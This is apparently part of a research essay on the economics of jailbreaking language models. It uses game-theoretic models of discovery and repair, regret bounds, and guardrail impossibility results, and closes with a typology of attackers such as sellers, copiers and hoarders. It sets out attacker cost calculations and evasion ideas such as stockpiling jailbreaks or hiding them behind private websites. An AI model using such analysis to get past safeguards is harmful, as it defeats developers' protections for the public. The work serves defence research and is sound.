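The benefit of extra discovery depends only on the product mμ, so the developer buys discovery until that product reaches a level set by the price of discovery. When cheaper repair leads the developer to raise μ, it needs less m to reach the same product and cuts its discovery spending to match. The chance of compromise depends on the same product, so it stays at one in three. At a repair price of about 1.7, m falls to the developer's starting level. Below that price, the developer has no extra discovery left to cut, so cheaper repair makes compromises rarer.

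Shortening compromises still helps the defender, particularly because faster repair makes long ones much rarer. If one weakness in three leads to a compromise and the repair rate is 1, about 1.7% of weaknesses lead to a compromise lasting more than three units of time. At a repair rate of 1.63, about 0.25% do.

The cost of attacking also changes what the developer should invest in. Majumdar and Chavan vary this cost while holding discovery at 0.6 per unit and repair at 1.2. When a unit of attacker effort costs only 0.125, deterrence is too expensive, and the developer should put all its extra spending into repair. Its total cost is then 4.10, compared with 6.57 if it could invest only in discovery. Once effort costs 0.6, deterrence is worthwhile, at a cost of 2.58. Once effort costs 4, the developer's starting rates are enough without extra spending. Wide patches move the developer in this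 direction by making each new jailbreak more expensive to find.

All of these numbers come from equations, and Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameters as "illustrative rather than calibrated". To check the equations, they ran a separate numerical optimiser on 300 random sets of parameters, and it found almost exactly the same minimum costs as their formulas. They also simulated the race and the repairs with random waiting times. The simulated attacker succeeded 49.8% of the time with both rates at 1, against a predicted 50%, and 33.4% of the time with extra investment in both discovery and repair, against a predicted 33.3%.

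This agreement shows the algebra is probably right. It gives no evidence about real attackers, because the simulation drew its waiting times from the same distributions the equations assume and gave the attacker the effort the theory prescribes. Testing the theory would require comparing developers with different discovery and repair rates to see whether attackers searched less where the rates were higher.

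### How far the game fits jailbreaks

The game covers a single weakness and ends when the developer finds or repairs it. An attacker facing a real model can look for another weakness. Tools bought for the first search make later searches cheaper, which raises θ, so a developer that deters newcomers may fail to deter an established group. Majumdar and Chavan leave a repeated version of the game to future work, including the possibilities that later updates undo earlier repairs and that safeguards interfere with harmless use.

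The game also assumes that both sides know every number, but leading developers rarely publish how long their repairs take, so an attacker has to guess. The attacker in the earlier example pays $5,000 for a jailbreak that earns $1,000 a day. If the developer repairs in two days but the attacker expects ten, the attacker goes ahead, loses $3,000, and still does two days of harm. Fast repair deters only attackers who know about it, so a fast developer has a reason to publish its repair times.

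The developer is no better informed about the attacker. Suppose it chooses rates of 2 and 2 to deter an attacker with θ = 4, but then faces one whose tools find weaknesses four times as fast for the same money. For that attacker, θ is 16 and the chance of compromise is 50%.

Because of how the attacker's costs are incurred, the chance of compromise approaches 100% as m approaches zero, at any fixed repair speed. For example, with θ = 4 and a repair rate of 100, a compromise lasts only a hundredth of a unit of time. If m is 0.0001, the attacker still wins 95% of races, but it searches so little that a race takes 500 units of time on average.

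This happens because the attacker pays once for a rate of search, and the search then continues at no further charge until somebody finds the weakness. If the developer almost never finds it, a tiny payment is enough for the attacker to succeed eventually. Even a small prize can justify that payment, so repair has to be extremely fast before the attacker gives up. With θ = 4 and m = 0.0001, the repair rate would have to reach 40,000, and a smaller m would require an even higher rate.

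Many real searches cost more the longer they last. FAR.AI, for example, paid for each query. Suppose the attacker instead pays c_A per unit of effort for every day of searching, and stops paying when either side finds the weakness. A race lasts 1/(ra + m) days on average, so the attacker's payoff becomes

(vr/μ − c_A) × a/(ra + m).

Whether this is positive depends only on the bracket. The attack pays if v/μ is greater than c_A/r, which is the average cost of searching until a success. That is the break-even rule from the start of this section with no immediate value, and m has disappeared from it. The developer's own testing still reduces how often the attacker wins, but it no longer affects whether searching is worthwhile, because an attacker who loses the race stops paying as well. Fast repair can now deter the attacker even if the developer never finds a weakness first. (If the attacker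 doesn't notice that the developer has removed the weakness and keeps paying to look for it, m matters again.)

Real attackers probably build or buy tools before they start, then pay for queries and replacement accounts as they go. Repair speed should therefore matter most to attackers who already have their tools, while an attacker deciding whether to build them also has to consider how often the developer will find weaknesses first.

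The game also leaves out immediate value. Adding V0 to the prize in the original version, with effort paid upfront, changes the deterrence condition to

m ≥ (V0 + v/μ) × r/c_A.

In the example with θ = 4, discovery and repair rates of 2 no longer deter the attacker if a jailbreak has an immediate value V0 of 1. If the developer keeps both rates at 2, the attacker succeeds 18% of the time. To restore deterrence, the developer could raise its discovery rate to 3 or its repair rate to 4. But if its discovery rate were 1 or less, no repair speed would be enough. Faster repair can deter the attacker only if V0 is less than m × c_A/r, where m is the developer's discovery rate. Otherwise the developer has to find weaknesses faster or raise the attacker's search cost.

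### A prize that repair cannot reduce

An older model, from *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023), covers the case where the attacker receives the whole prize at once. It adapts a Cold War model of weapons deployment to computer security. The defender first pays to reduce s, the chance that a single attempt breaks into its system. The attacker then chooses how many attempts to make, at a cost of c each, and gains G if at least one succeeds. The model doesn't include repair, so the defender can discourage attacks only by reducing s.

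The attacker gives up when s falls to 1 − e^(−c/G), which is close to c/G when c is much smaller than G. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, an attempt costs $3,500 (c) and success brings in $70,000 (G), so the defender has to reduce s to about 4.9%. They call the cost of reaching that threshold the "Price of Deterrence".

As in Majumdar and Chavan's game, better defence can lead to more attacks before it stops them. In the $70,000 example, the attacker's best number of attempts is 3.8 when half of all attempts succeed. It rises to 7.4 when 12.7% succeed, then falls to zero when 4.9% succeed. (The model allows fractions of an attempt.) The chance of a breach falls throughout, from 93% to 63% and then to zero.

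Jailbreak attempts are so cheap that this threshold is hard to meet. If an attempt costs five cents and success is worth $1,000, the defender has to get s below one in 20,000. In Anthropic's test of its latest guard classifier, testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries. At five cents each, those queries would cost about $9,900, so query fees alone might deter an attacker with less than that to gain. That figure rests on a single discovery and leaves out the testers' time, which would have cost an attacker far more than the queries.

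Ebel and Mitra also find that a defender should not always buy all the deterrence it could, but in their model the best choice can change abruptly. In one example, a breach would cost the defender $100,000 and earn the attacker the same amount, and each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. If each attempt initially has a 79% chance of success, deterrence costs about $89,800. Without any extra spending, the defender's expected loss is about $93,600, so it should pay for deterrence in full. If the initial chance is 80%, deterrence costs about $95,400 and the expected loss is about $93,800, so the defender should spend nothing extra. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, by contrast, the developer's best investment rises gradually to the level that deters the attacker as discovery becomes cheaper.

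### The cost to harmless users

Neither of these games penalizes the developer for blocking harmless requests. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) does include such a penalty. It studies image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with changes too small for a person to see. The known defences make the classifier less accurate on ordinary images, in one case reducing accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%.

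In their game, an attack pays if its success rate is greater than

(cost of an attempt + penalty for failure) / (reward for success + penalty for failure).

Samsinger and colleagues expect the cost of an attempt and the penalty for failure to be close to zero in practice, so a rational attacker always attacks. A developer can change the penalty. If an attempt costs five cents and success is worth $100, attacking pays at any success rate above 0.05%. If each failure also costs the attacker a $20 account, the success rate has to exceed 16.7%.

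The defender also has a threshold, the share of images that must be attacked before a defence reduces total errors. If a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 8 percentage points and raises it on attacked images by 40, that threshold is 8/(8 + 40), or about 17%. Samsinger and colleagues find thresholds of about 17% and 10% for two sets of published defences. They expect attackers to reach a far smaller share of images in practice, perhaps 1%, in which case the defender should leave the classifier undefended.

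Both sides in this game choose at the same time, which makes deterrence hard to sustain. If attackers stopped, the defender could recover the lost accuracy by dropping the defence, and the attackers would then return. Majumdar and Chavan avoid this problem by having the developer commit to its rates first. To deter attacks this way, a real developer has to keep paying for testers and repair staff after attacks fall, and attackers have to expect that it will.

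Guard classifiers for language models have a much lower threshold than the image defences. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of requests and blocked about 82 more of every 100 test jailbreaks. By the same formula, they would reduce total errors if more than about 0.46% of requests were jailbreak attempts. Most services probably receive a smaller share than that. But the formula treats a wrongly refused request as equally bad as a successful jailbreak, a simplification that Samsinger and colleagues acknowledge in their own game. If a successful jailbreak is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about five attempts per million requests.

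## What many rounds of repair achieve without a bound on mistakes

An attacker who loses one jailbreak to a patch can look for another, so whether attacking pays depends on a whole series of searches. Let Cₖ be the search cost in cycle k and F the one-off cost of the attacker's tools. On average, each jailbreak still brings in V0 + v/μ, its immediate value plus its earnings until the repair. After K cycles, the attacker's average profit is

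K(V0 + v/μ) − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_K) − F.

If repair speed doesn't change, the first term grows by the same amount in every cycle. The long-run result then depends on whether searching gets more or less expensive. In the table's hypothetical case, each jailbreak earns $2,000 before its repair, the first search costs $500 and the tools cost $5,000. The attacker stops when the next search would cost more than $2,000, or after 20 cycles.

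| Search cost after each patch | Jailbreaks found | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% | 20 | $30,608 |
| Stays the same | 20 | $25,000 |
| Rises by 25% | 7 | $1,463 |
| Rises by 50% | 4 | −$1,063 |

An attacker who foresees the 50% rises won't buy the tools, but a group that already owns them still makes $3,938 from four jailbreaks.

Falling costs can also justify a search that loses money. If the first search costs $3,000 and each later one costs 10% less, the attacker loses money on each of the first four jailbreaks but, ignoring the cost of tools, has made an overall profit by the tenth. A developer that checked only the first round would wrongly conclude that it had deterred this attacker.

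### Whether searching gets more expensive

If the supply of jailbreaks is fixed, patches make searching more expensive, slowly at first and then steeply. In the earlier pool of 10,000 candidates at $1 per try, ten families of ten jailbreaks work, and each patch blocks one family. The average search costs $100 before any patch, $111 after the first, $200 after the fifth, $333 after the seventh and $1,000 after the ninth. An attacker who earns $300 per jailbreak therefore gives up after the seventh patch, when 30 jailbreaks still work.

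Attackers also get better at choosing what to try. Against Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's expert picked working candidates about 12 times as often as random search did. The same improvement here would cut the $1,000 search to about $82, less than the attacker paid for the first search, before any patch. Attackers might not improve as much on the last family, though, because the expert mostly did better where random search already did well, and a developer is likely to patch those places early. New models and features can also add families. If a new family appears for each one the developer blocks, the search cost never rises.

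The evidence doesn't show which effect is stronger. The AI Security Institute's experts needed about 40 times as long to break the later of two models, which suggests defences were improving faster than attacks. But the two models differed in much more than the number of patches. A proper test would follow one system through many patches and record how much effort the same attackers need for each new jailbreak.

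### Moving the defence towards what attackers use

A developer can limit an attacker's profit without knowing how many weaknesses exist. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) studied a defender who learns about each weak point only when somebody attacks it. They compared this defender with one who knows the whole system in advance but must choose a single fixed defence.

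They describe the system as an attack graph. Its points are states, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and its arrows are steps an attacker can take from one state to another. An attack is a path along the arrows, and it earns the rewards at the points it reaches. The defender divides a budget B among the arrows. Spending d(e) on arrow e makes that step cost the attacker d(e)/w(e), where w(e) is the arrow's attack surface. A larger surface is harder to defend, so each dollar adds less to the attacker's cost. For an attack a against a defence d,

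cost(a, d) = the sum of d(e)/w(e) over the arrows in the path,

profit(a, d) = payoff(a) − cost(a, d),

return on attack = payoff(a)/cost(a, d).

Attacks in this model always succeed, so the defender can only make them more expensive and hope that the attacker will eventually prefer to do something else. Each arrow stands for many flaws, so for a language model it might represent a domain such as biology or hacking, and the budget might be the staff who work on each domain's safeguards.

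After each round, the defender sees which arrows the attacker used and moves budget towards them by a rule called multiplicative weights. If every surface is 1 and an arrow has featured in n attacks, its weight is β⁻ⁿ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. The arrow's share of the budget is its weight divided by the total. With β = 0.7, one more attack multiplies an arrow's weight by about 1.43. Barth and colleagues set

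β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln|E| / (s + 1)))

after s rounds, where |E| is the number of arrows seen so far. This moves β towards 1 over time, so a single attack shifts less and less of the budget.

In one example, targets A and B are each one step from the start and each have a surface of 1. A successful attack earns $900 at A and $300 at B, and the defender has a budget of $1,000. If the defender knew the rewards, its best fixed defence would put $800 on A and $200 on B, leaving the attacker a profit of $100 at either target. The next table shows what happens when the defender doesn't know the rewards and the attacker always picks the more profitable target.

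| Round | Budget on A | Budget on B | Target attacked | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | A | $900 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $0 | B | $300 |
| 3 | $500 | $500 | A | $400 |
| 4 | $614 | $386 | A | $286 |
| 5 | $700 | $300 | A | $200 |
| 6 | $764 | $236 | A | $136 |
| 7 | $813 | $187 | B | $113 |
| 8 | $740 | $260 | A | $160 |

By round 6 the defender is close to the best fixed defence, although it never learned what either target was worth. Adjusting gradually matters because if the defender always moved its whole budget to the last target attacked, an attacker could alternate between A and B, pay nothing and make $600 per round on average.

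Barth and colleagues prove a limit on how much the defender loses by having to learn. Over T rounds, the attacker's average profit exceeds what the same attacks would have earned against any fixed defence by at most

B√(ln|E| / 2T) + B(ln|E| + w̄)/T,

where w̄ is the average of 1/w(e) over all arrows. This is a bound on the defender's regret. In the example it comes to $76 per round after 100 rounds, $20 after 1,000 and $6 after 10,000. The fixed defence of $800 and $200 holds every attack to $100, so over 1,000 rounds the attacker averages at most $120, whatever order of targets it chooses.

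They prove a similar result for return on attack. The attacker's overall return against the learning defender is at most 1 + α times its return against the best fixed defence once

T ≥ [(13/√2) × (1 + 1/α) × W]² × ln|E|,

where W is the total surface of the arrows leaving the start. To guarantee a return within 10% in the two-target example, the formula requires about 28,000 rounds. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case.

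### Profit can fall while attacks keep succeeding

In the $1,000 example, the attacker succeeds in every round and has no reason to stop, because about $100 of profit remains each time. The regret bound still holds, since it limits the attacker's profit, not the number of successes. A mistake bound would be impossible here because the attacker can keep succeeding forever.

If the budget rises to $1,400, the best fixed defence puts $1,000 on A and $400 on B, and the attacker loses $100 per attack on either. By the regret bound, anyone who makes 111 attacks against the learning defender loses money overall, even though all 111 succeed. A sensible attacker makes $900, $300, $200 and $41 in the first four rounds, finds both targets unprofitable in the fifth and quits with $1,441. The defender makes further attacks unprofitable only after suffering four profitable ones, and a succession of attackers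 with new ideas could each collect such early profits.

The result is hard to apply to jailbreaks mainly because attackers come up with new ideas. The defender spends nothing on an arrow until somebody uses it, so the first attack along each one costs the attacker nothing. Suppose the defender has a budget of $1,000 and there are 1,000 separate weaknesses, each attacked once. The best fixed defence spreads the money evenly and makes each attack cost $1, while attacks against the learning defender cost nothing. Regret is only $1 per round, but neither defence would deter an attacker who earns $900 per attack. The bound is useful only if some fixed defence would have worked well, which requires attackers to keep returning to a limited number of weak points.

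The proof also assumes that the defender can move its budget freely. A developer can reassign testers from biology to hacking within days, but it can't so easily undo an expensive choice such as building a separate classifier for one domain. In one respect the assumption is too pessimistic about developers, because moving budget away from an arrow removes that arrow's protection, whereas a patched jailbreak may stay blocked after the staff move on. A fixed limit on false refusals is closer to the proof's budget, because being stricter about one topic means being more lenient about another.

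The defender must also be able to see attacks. If the defender in the example never noticed attacks on B, it would put all its defenses on A and leave B undefended in every round.

Barth and colleagues exclude catastrophic attacks because a defender can't apply what it learned if there is no next round. A good average over many rounds doesn't make up for an irreparable loss in one of them. An attacker who profits little can still do others serious harm. The averages also take time to settle. Sangfor dealt with 14 new threats in three months. If each counts as one round, 111 rounds would take about two years at that rate.

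Within these limits, learning from attacks can beat planning. Suppose a system has 20 equally exposed targets and only one is valuable, but the defender doesn't know which. A defender that plans ahead can do little better than spread its budget evenly, which gives an attacker 20 times the return it would get if the whole budget protected the valuable target. A defender that moves its budget toward the targets being attacked soon concentrates it on the valuable one. The same rule works whether attackers want the highest profit or the highest return per dollar, while a defence planned for one of these aims can fail badly against the other. In one of Barth and colleagues' examples, the plan that minimises attackers' profit leaves a small target unprotected, so attacking it costs nothing and the return per dollar is unlimited.

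### Waiting to see which attack comes

A defender may sometimes save money by waiting to see where attackers strike before paying for protection. Suppose protecting each of ten weak points costs $1,000, and attackers will use only one of them, but nobody knows which. Protecting all ten costs $10,000. Waiting costs the loss from one attack plus $1,000 for the repair, so waiting is cheaper if the loss is below $9,000. If attackers move on after each repair and use three weak points in all, waiting is cheaper only if the loss from each attack is below about $2,333.

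Böhme and Moore (2010) call their model of this problem the iterated weakest link. The defender faces a list of threats and has only a rough idea of what each would cost an attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and carries out the cheapest unprotected threat if it is profitable. The defender can then block that threat, and the attacker moves to the next cheapest.

Their model was partly inspired by bank card fraud in Britain. Banks introduced cards with chips and PINs, and fraud in shops fell as they had expected. But criminals switched to foreign cash machines without the new protection and to purchases made without the card present, and they did so faster than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began issuing card readers to check PINs for online transactions.

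The main example has 25 threats. The cheapest is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each of the others costs $1,000 more than the last. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The table compares a defender that must buy all its protection at the start with one that can add more later. The uncertainty score measures how far the true costs of attacks may differ from the defender's estimates.

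| Uncertainty | Threats blocked, no later purchases | Rounds with an attack | Threats blocked at the start, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender that can invest only once buys an extra defence when it is slightly uncertain, but none when it is very uncertain, because it can't tell which ones would help. A defender that can respond later starts with fewer defences as uncertainty grows, but it never gives up altogether. At an uncertainty of 1, it suffers more than twice as many attacks as the defender that invests once, but its return on security spending is higher, at 52.8% compared with 31.2%, because it wastes less on threats that never materialise.

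Waiting therefore makes sense only if the defender can afford to be attacked. In the example, the $25,000 loss is 2.5% of the $1 million asset, so the defender can absorb several. The model also leaves out harm to others. Böhme and Moore note that a public policy response may still be necessary when a defender saves money by exposing others to attack. If defences require a large upfront investment, moderate uncertainty favours buying more of them early.

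*The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds testing before release to the model, treating secure software development as an investment that reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. For a language model, testers could estimate how much each family of jailbreaks would cost an attacker and show the developer which families it needs to fix before launch.

### How long it takes to clear a set of jailbreaks

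Barth and colleagues let weaknesses remain open forever, while Majumdar and Chavan ask when repairs will close them all. If repairs work and last, and each of N open attacks has at least a chance ε of discovery in every round, a given attack survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The chance that any of the N survives is no greater than the sum of their individual chances, so

P(some attack is still open after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ.

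Adding this up over all rounds, Majumdar and Chavan find that the expected time to clear the set is at most N/ε.

That simple limit can be far too high. For 1,024 attacks with a 1% chance of discovery, N/ε is 102,400 rounds. Because no probability can exceed 1, the bound can be capped at 1 in the early rounds before summing, which gives about 790 rounds. The rounds need not be independent, so testers can change their methods as they learn, provided that no open attack's chance of discovery falls below ε.

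Repeated testing can still guarantee that an attack is eventually found when its chance of discovery falls each round, as long as the chance doesn't fall too quickly. Suppose testers gradually lose interest in one type of attack, and its chance of discovery in round t, starting from round 2, is 1/t. The chance that it survives to the end of round n is then 1/n, which shrinks to zero. If the chance of discovery falls as 1/t² instead, the attack has about a 50% chance of never being found. Majumdar and Chavan's general condition is that the chances of discovery must add up to infinity over all rounds. A testing method that can find an attack may therefore fail to guarantee its discovery if the developer uses the method too rarely.

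When new attacks keep becoming possible, the number of open attacks may never reach zero, even though each one is eventually repaired. If five new attacks become possible each round and testers have a 1% chance per round of finding each open one, the number settles at around 500, and each attack stays open for 100 rounds on average. Doubling the chance of discovery halves the number to 250, but more rounds at the same rate don't reduce it further. Once the number settles, the effort an attacker needs to find an open attack also stops rising, unless the developer speeds up discovery or adds new weaknesses more slowly.

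### Whether old repairs last

All of these coverage results require old repairs to survive later updates. Even rare failures can prevent a developer from ever finishing. Suppose each open attack has a chance ε of repair in a round, and each repaired one has a chance δ of working again after an update. In the long run, the share that is open is

δ/(ε + δ).

With ε at 1% and δ at 0.1%, about 9% of attacks are open at any time, or 93 out of 1,024. To bring the average down to about one open attack, the developer would have to cut δ to 0.001%, a thousandth of the rate at which it finds open attacks. A failed repair also makes an attacker's search easier, because retrying an old jailbreak takes almost no effort.

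Sangfor's guard kept its gains against one family of jailbreaks through five later updates. But its release test allows a five-point loss on an earlier threat. If a company compares each version only with the one before it, four such losses could add up to 20 points without any update failing the test.

Majumdar and Chavan propose checking every updated guard against two growing collections, one of confirmed attacks it must block and one of harmless requests it must allow. A guard that blocks everything therefore fails. They built a small demonstration using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses. Passing proves only that the guard handles the listed cases. A developer that wants to claim protection against a whole family of attacks needs a separate argument for the unlisted ones.

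If a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, seeing an old jailbreak fail once proves little. To be 95% confident that it works less than 1% of the time, a tester needs to see it fail about 300 times without a success. Testing 100 past jailbreaks this way takes 30,000 queries per update, or $1,500 at an assumed five cents each. At that price, checking known attacks is far cheaper than paying experts to look for new ones.

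### Why a fixed set of guardrails is not enough

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no single set of rules can block every jailbreak. If one could, developers would not need to keep making repairs. His proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

The proof concerns statements of the form "no program of n bits or fewer prints this prompt". Anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text, so there are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs that short. The statement must be true of some forbidden prompts. If a checker could verify it for one of them, a programmer could write a program that tries every forbidden prompt and every possible proof, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. Most of this program stays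 the same whatever n is, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits when n is a million. For a large enough n, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program of n bits or fewer can print. Because this is a contradiction, the checker can't verify the statement for any forbidden prompt when n is that large.

Vassilev's proof doesn't quite support his conclusion that some jailbreaks will evade any policy. The proof concerns how far a prompt can be compressed, and a guard can block a prompt without settling that question. For example, a guard that refuses everything lets no jailbreak through. Vassilev extends the argument to models that accept only prompts of limited length. For these, a large enough table could in principle list the right decision for every prompt, though he is right that no organisation could test them all.

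*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a more precise result that takes harmless requests into account. For a language model that can produce any finite text, it proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar limit for guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run. It also shows that no finite blacklist can cover a non-trivial set of dangerous programs, because such a set is infinite.

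None of this shows how often a developer's guard will fail, as *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* points out. It also doesn't conflict with Majumdar and Chavan's theorems, which allow the guard to change. Suppose the possible attacks form an endless list and the developer blocks one more each round, in order. After 1,000 rounds, attack 1,001 still works, and the guard is just as incomplete after any other number of rounds. But the developer blocks attack 1,001 in the next round, and eventually blocks every attack on the list. Vassilev recommends searching for new jailbreaks and updating the rules to cover them, since a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones.

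An incomplete defence can still deter an attacker if the remaining attacks cost too much. In Böhme and Moore's example without uncertainty, the defender blocks the 11 cheapest threats and leaves the other 14 open permanently. Nobody uses those 14 because each would cost an attacker between $26,000 and $39,000.

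## Which attackers fast repair deters and which it does not

A weakness that costs $26,000 to exploit deters an attacker who would gain $25,000 from it, but not one who would gain $1 million. Attackers also differ in how long they need a jailbreak to work, how much they can spend and how easily a developer notices them. In the break-even rule, fast repair reduces what a jailbreak earns over time but does not change its immediate value V0 or its search cost C, so its effect ranges from large to none depending on the attacker.

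The types below follow from that rule, not from a count of real attackers, so they don't show how common each type is. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mentions that people have already used AI models to help plan terrorist attacks, design explosives and develop exploits. It doesn't say how long they needed access or whether they needed a jailbreak, the two facts that would determine each person's type.

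### Sellers and heavy users

Someone who sells access to a jailbroken model, or depends on one for daily work, loses income as soon as the developer patches the jailbreak. If the developer stops each jailbreak 16 hours after its first use, an attacker who spends $14,000 to find each one has to earn more than $21,000 a day to make a profit. An attacker who spends $278 has to earn more than $417 a day.

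Finding more customers helps a seller less than one might expect. Suppose each use earns 50 cents. At the 2% chance of detection per use assumed earlier, the seller earns $25 on average before the developer notices. More customers bring that moment forward without changing the $25, so they add income only during the repair. At 1,000 uses a day, a 16-hour repair brings in another $333. The seller's average income per jailbreak is

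u/q + uNR,

where u is the income per use, q the chance that monitoring catches a use, N the number of uses per day and R the repair time in days. If monitoring catches only one use in 10,000, the first term rises to $5,000. Halving the repair time then cuts the seller's income by just 3%, while doubling the chance of detection cuts it by almost half.

Sellers also have to let buyers find them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what an amateur might pay. A seller who charges 500 people $20 each takes in $10,000, but the developer can buy the same jailbreak once for $20 and patch it for everyone. A seller can hide the jailbreak by passing customers' requests through a private website, but the developer could then send a distinctive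 request through the site and look for it in its own traffic.

Because the seller is paid in advance, they keep the $10,000 even if a patch arrives the next day, and the customers bear the loss. Those customers will presumably pay less next time, so fast repair deters this seller only after some buyers have lost their money.

### People who copy shared jailbreaks

Casual users who copy a jailbreak from a forum put almost no time or money into searching, so there is little investment to deter. Fast repair works on them by reducing the supply of working jailbreaks. Suppose a new public jailbreak appears ten days after each patch, on average. If repairs take 20 days, a working jailbreak is available 67% of the time. That share falls to 17% with two-day repairs and to 6% with 16-hour repairs.

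Piet and colleagues retrained a guard every week. It faced mostly copied jailbreaks and missed only 0.3% of them, which suggests that developers can keep up with people who copy jailbreaks. But a popular jailbreak may attract most of its users on the first day. If half of the people who will ever copy it do so within 16 hours, a repair that takes 16 hours stops only the other half.

Copying also lets a novice with a serious purpose skip the search that an expert has already done. Clymer and colleagues point out that people who find and share jailbreaks may not intend any misuse themselves, yet one shared universal jailbreak could greatly increase the risk from novices. An estimate of how long a novice would need to jailbreak a model is therefore reassuring only while no working jailbreak is circulating.

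### Hobbyists and researchers

A person who breaks models for recognition or a bounty earns one reward per jailbreak and gains little from its continued use. Faster repair doesn't reduce that reward and may make rewards more frequent. Suppose a jailbreak attracts attention only if no other is publicly known to work, and each takes ten days to find after the previous one is repaired. An attacker could then collect about 12 rewards a year if each repair takes 20 days, and about 30 if it takes two.

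Making jailbreaks harder to find would discourage some of these people, but the developer may not want that. When they report privately, they find weaknesses before attackers do, though any who publish first give copiers jailbreaks to use. The developer therefore has more to gain from encouraging them to report privately than from stopping their search.

Bounties can also show how well the safeguards are working. Clymer and colleagues propose letting testers search for jailbreaks continuously after release and using the time they need to find one as a running estimate of attackers' effort. They would pay bounty hunters only for successes and advise against hiring testers who own shares in the developer, since such testers could profit from failing.

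A developer offering a bounty has to compete with other buyers. If amateurs will pay up to $30,000 for a jailbreak, a $15,000 bounty may not attract a researcher who cares only about money. The researcher could also take the bounty and sell the jailbreak elsewhere, but only until the developer patched it.

### Attackers who keep a jailbreak for later

Monitors can't detect a jailbreak that nobody has used. Its exposure window hasn't started, so repair speed doesn't yet matter. An attacker who waits to use it still risks losing it, because somebody else may report it or the developer may change the system for another reason.

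People who collect zero-days, software flaws with no public fix, take the same risk. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the US research organisation RAND, covers more than 200 exploits for such flaws from 2002 to 2016. The data came from a group RAND calls BUSBY. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after discovery. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpiled flaws in a typical year, and 0.87% over 90 days.

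Hoarding would be cheap at those rates. A $14,000 jailbreak would lose an average of about $800 in value if kept for a year and about $120 if kept for 90 days.

The figures may not represent even software well. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the data set is small and possibly unusual, and Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws became public, not how often a rival found them in secret. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a source at Exodus, which has supplied an exploit to a law enforcement customer, puts an exploit's average life closer to one year and the maximum at three. The exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average, much nearer that estimate.

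Jailbreaks for hosted models probably last even less time. The research organisation Epoch AI lists release dates of 24 November 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5 February 2026 for Opus 4.6 and 16 April 2026 for Opus 4.7, or about ten weeks between versions. An exploit that lasted 6.9 years would outlast around 35 releases at that rate. A jailbreak may carry over to the next version, and the old version may remain available for a time, but the attacker can't rely on either. Ablon and Bogart also found flaws that programmers had unknowingly removed when they rewrote code. Retraining a model or its guard could remove a jailbreak in the same way.

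Stockpiled jailbreaks are also riskier to test than stockpiled software exploits. An attacker can test a software exploit on a private computer, but has to send a jailbreak for a hosted model to the developer's servers, where a monitor may catch it. Some customers also take months to install a software patch, so the exploit keeps some of its value, whereas the developer of a hosted model can update it for everyone at once.

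Skilled attackers may have little need for a stockpile anyway if they can find a jailbreak within hours of needing one. The UK's AI Security Institute needed about six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, whereas BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

Hoarding makes most sense for a short, planned operation. An attacker with five jailbreaks from separate families, each lasting two days once used, has ten days of access. At $14,000 each, the jailbreaks cost $70,000. Faster repair shortens the operation but doesn't prevent it, and if all the value comes on the first day, the attacker needs only one jailbreak.

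### Attackers who need only a few answers

Peng and colleagues concede that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single harmful output can directly cause substantial harm. V0 is then almost all of the attacker's gain, so repair speed barely matters.

An attacker who wants to hurt people may not care about profit, in which case the limit is their budget. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. If a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find on average, and every try is equally likely to succeed, a person with $30,000 has about an 88% chance of finding one before the money runs out. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would have to raise the average cost to about $585,000.

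Serious projects may need much more than one answer. Peng and colleagues leave this open, but Clymer and colleagues base their argument on it. They assume that novices can cause large-scale harm only after more than two weeks of effort, and their hypothetical experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. Suppose a project needs 60 answers, which takes 20 days at that rate, and each jailbreak takes seven hours to find. The attacker spends seven hours searching if the first jailbreak keeps working, but 140 hours if the developer patches each one within a day, because the project then needs 20 jailbreaks.

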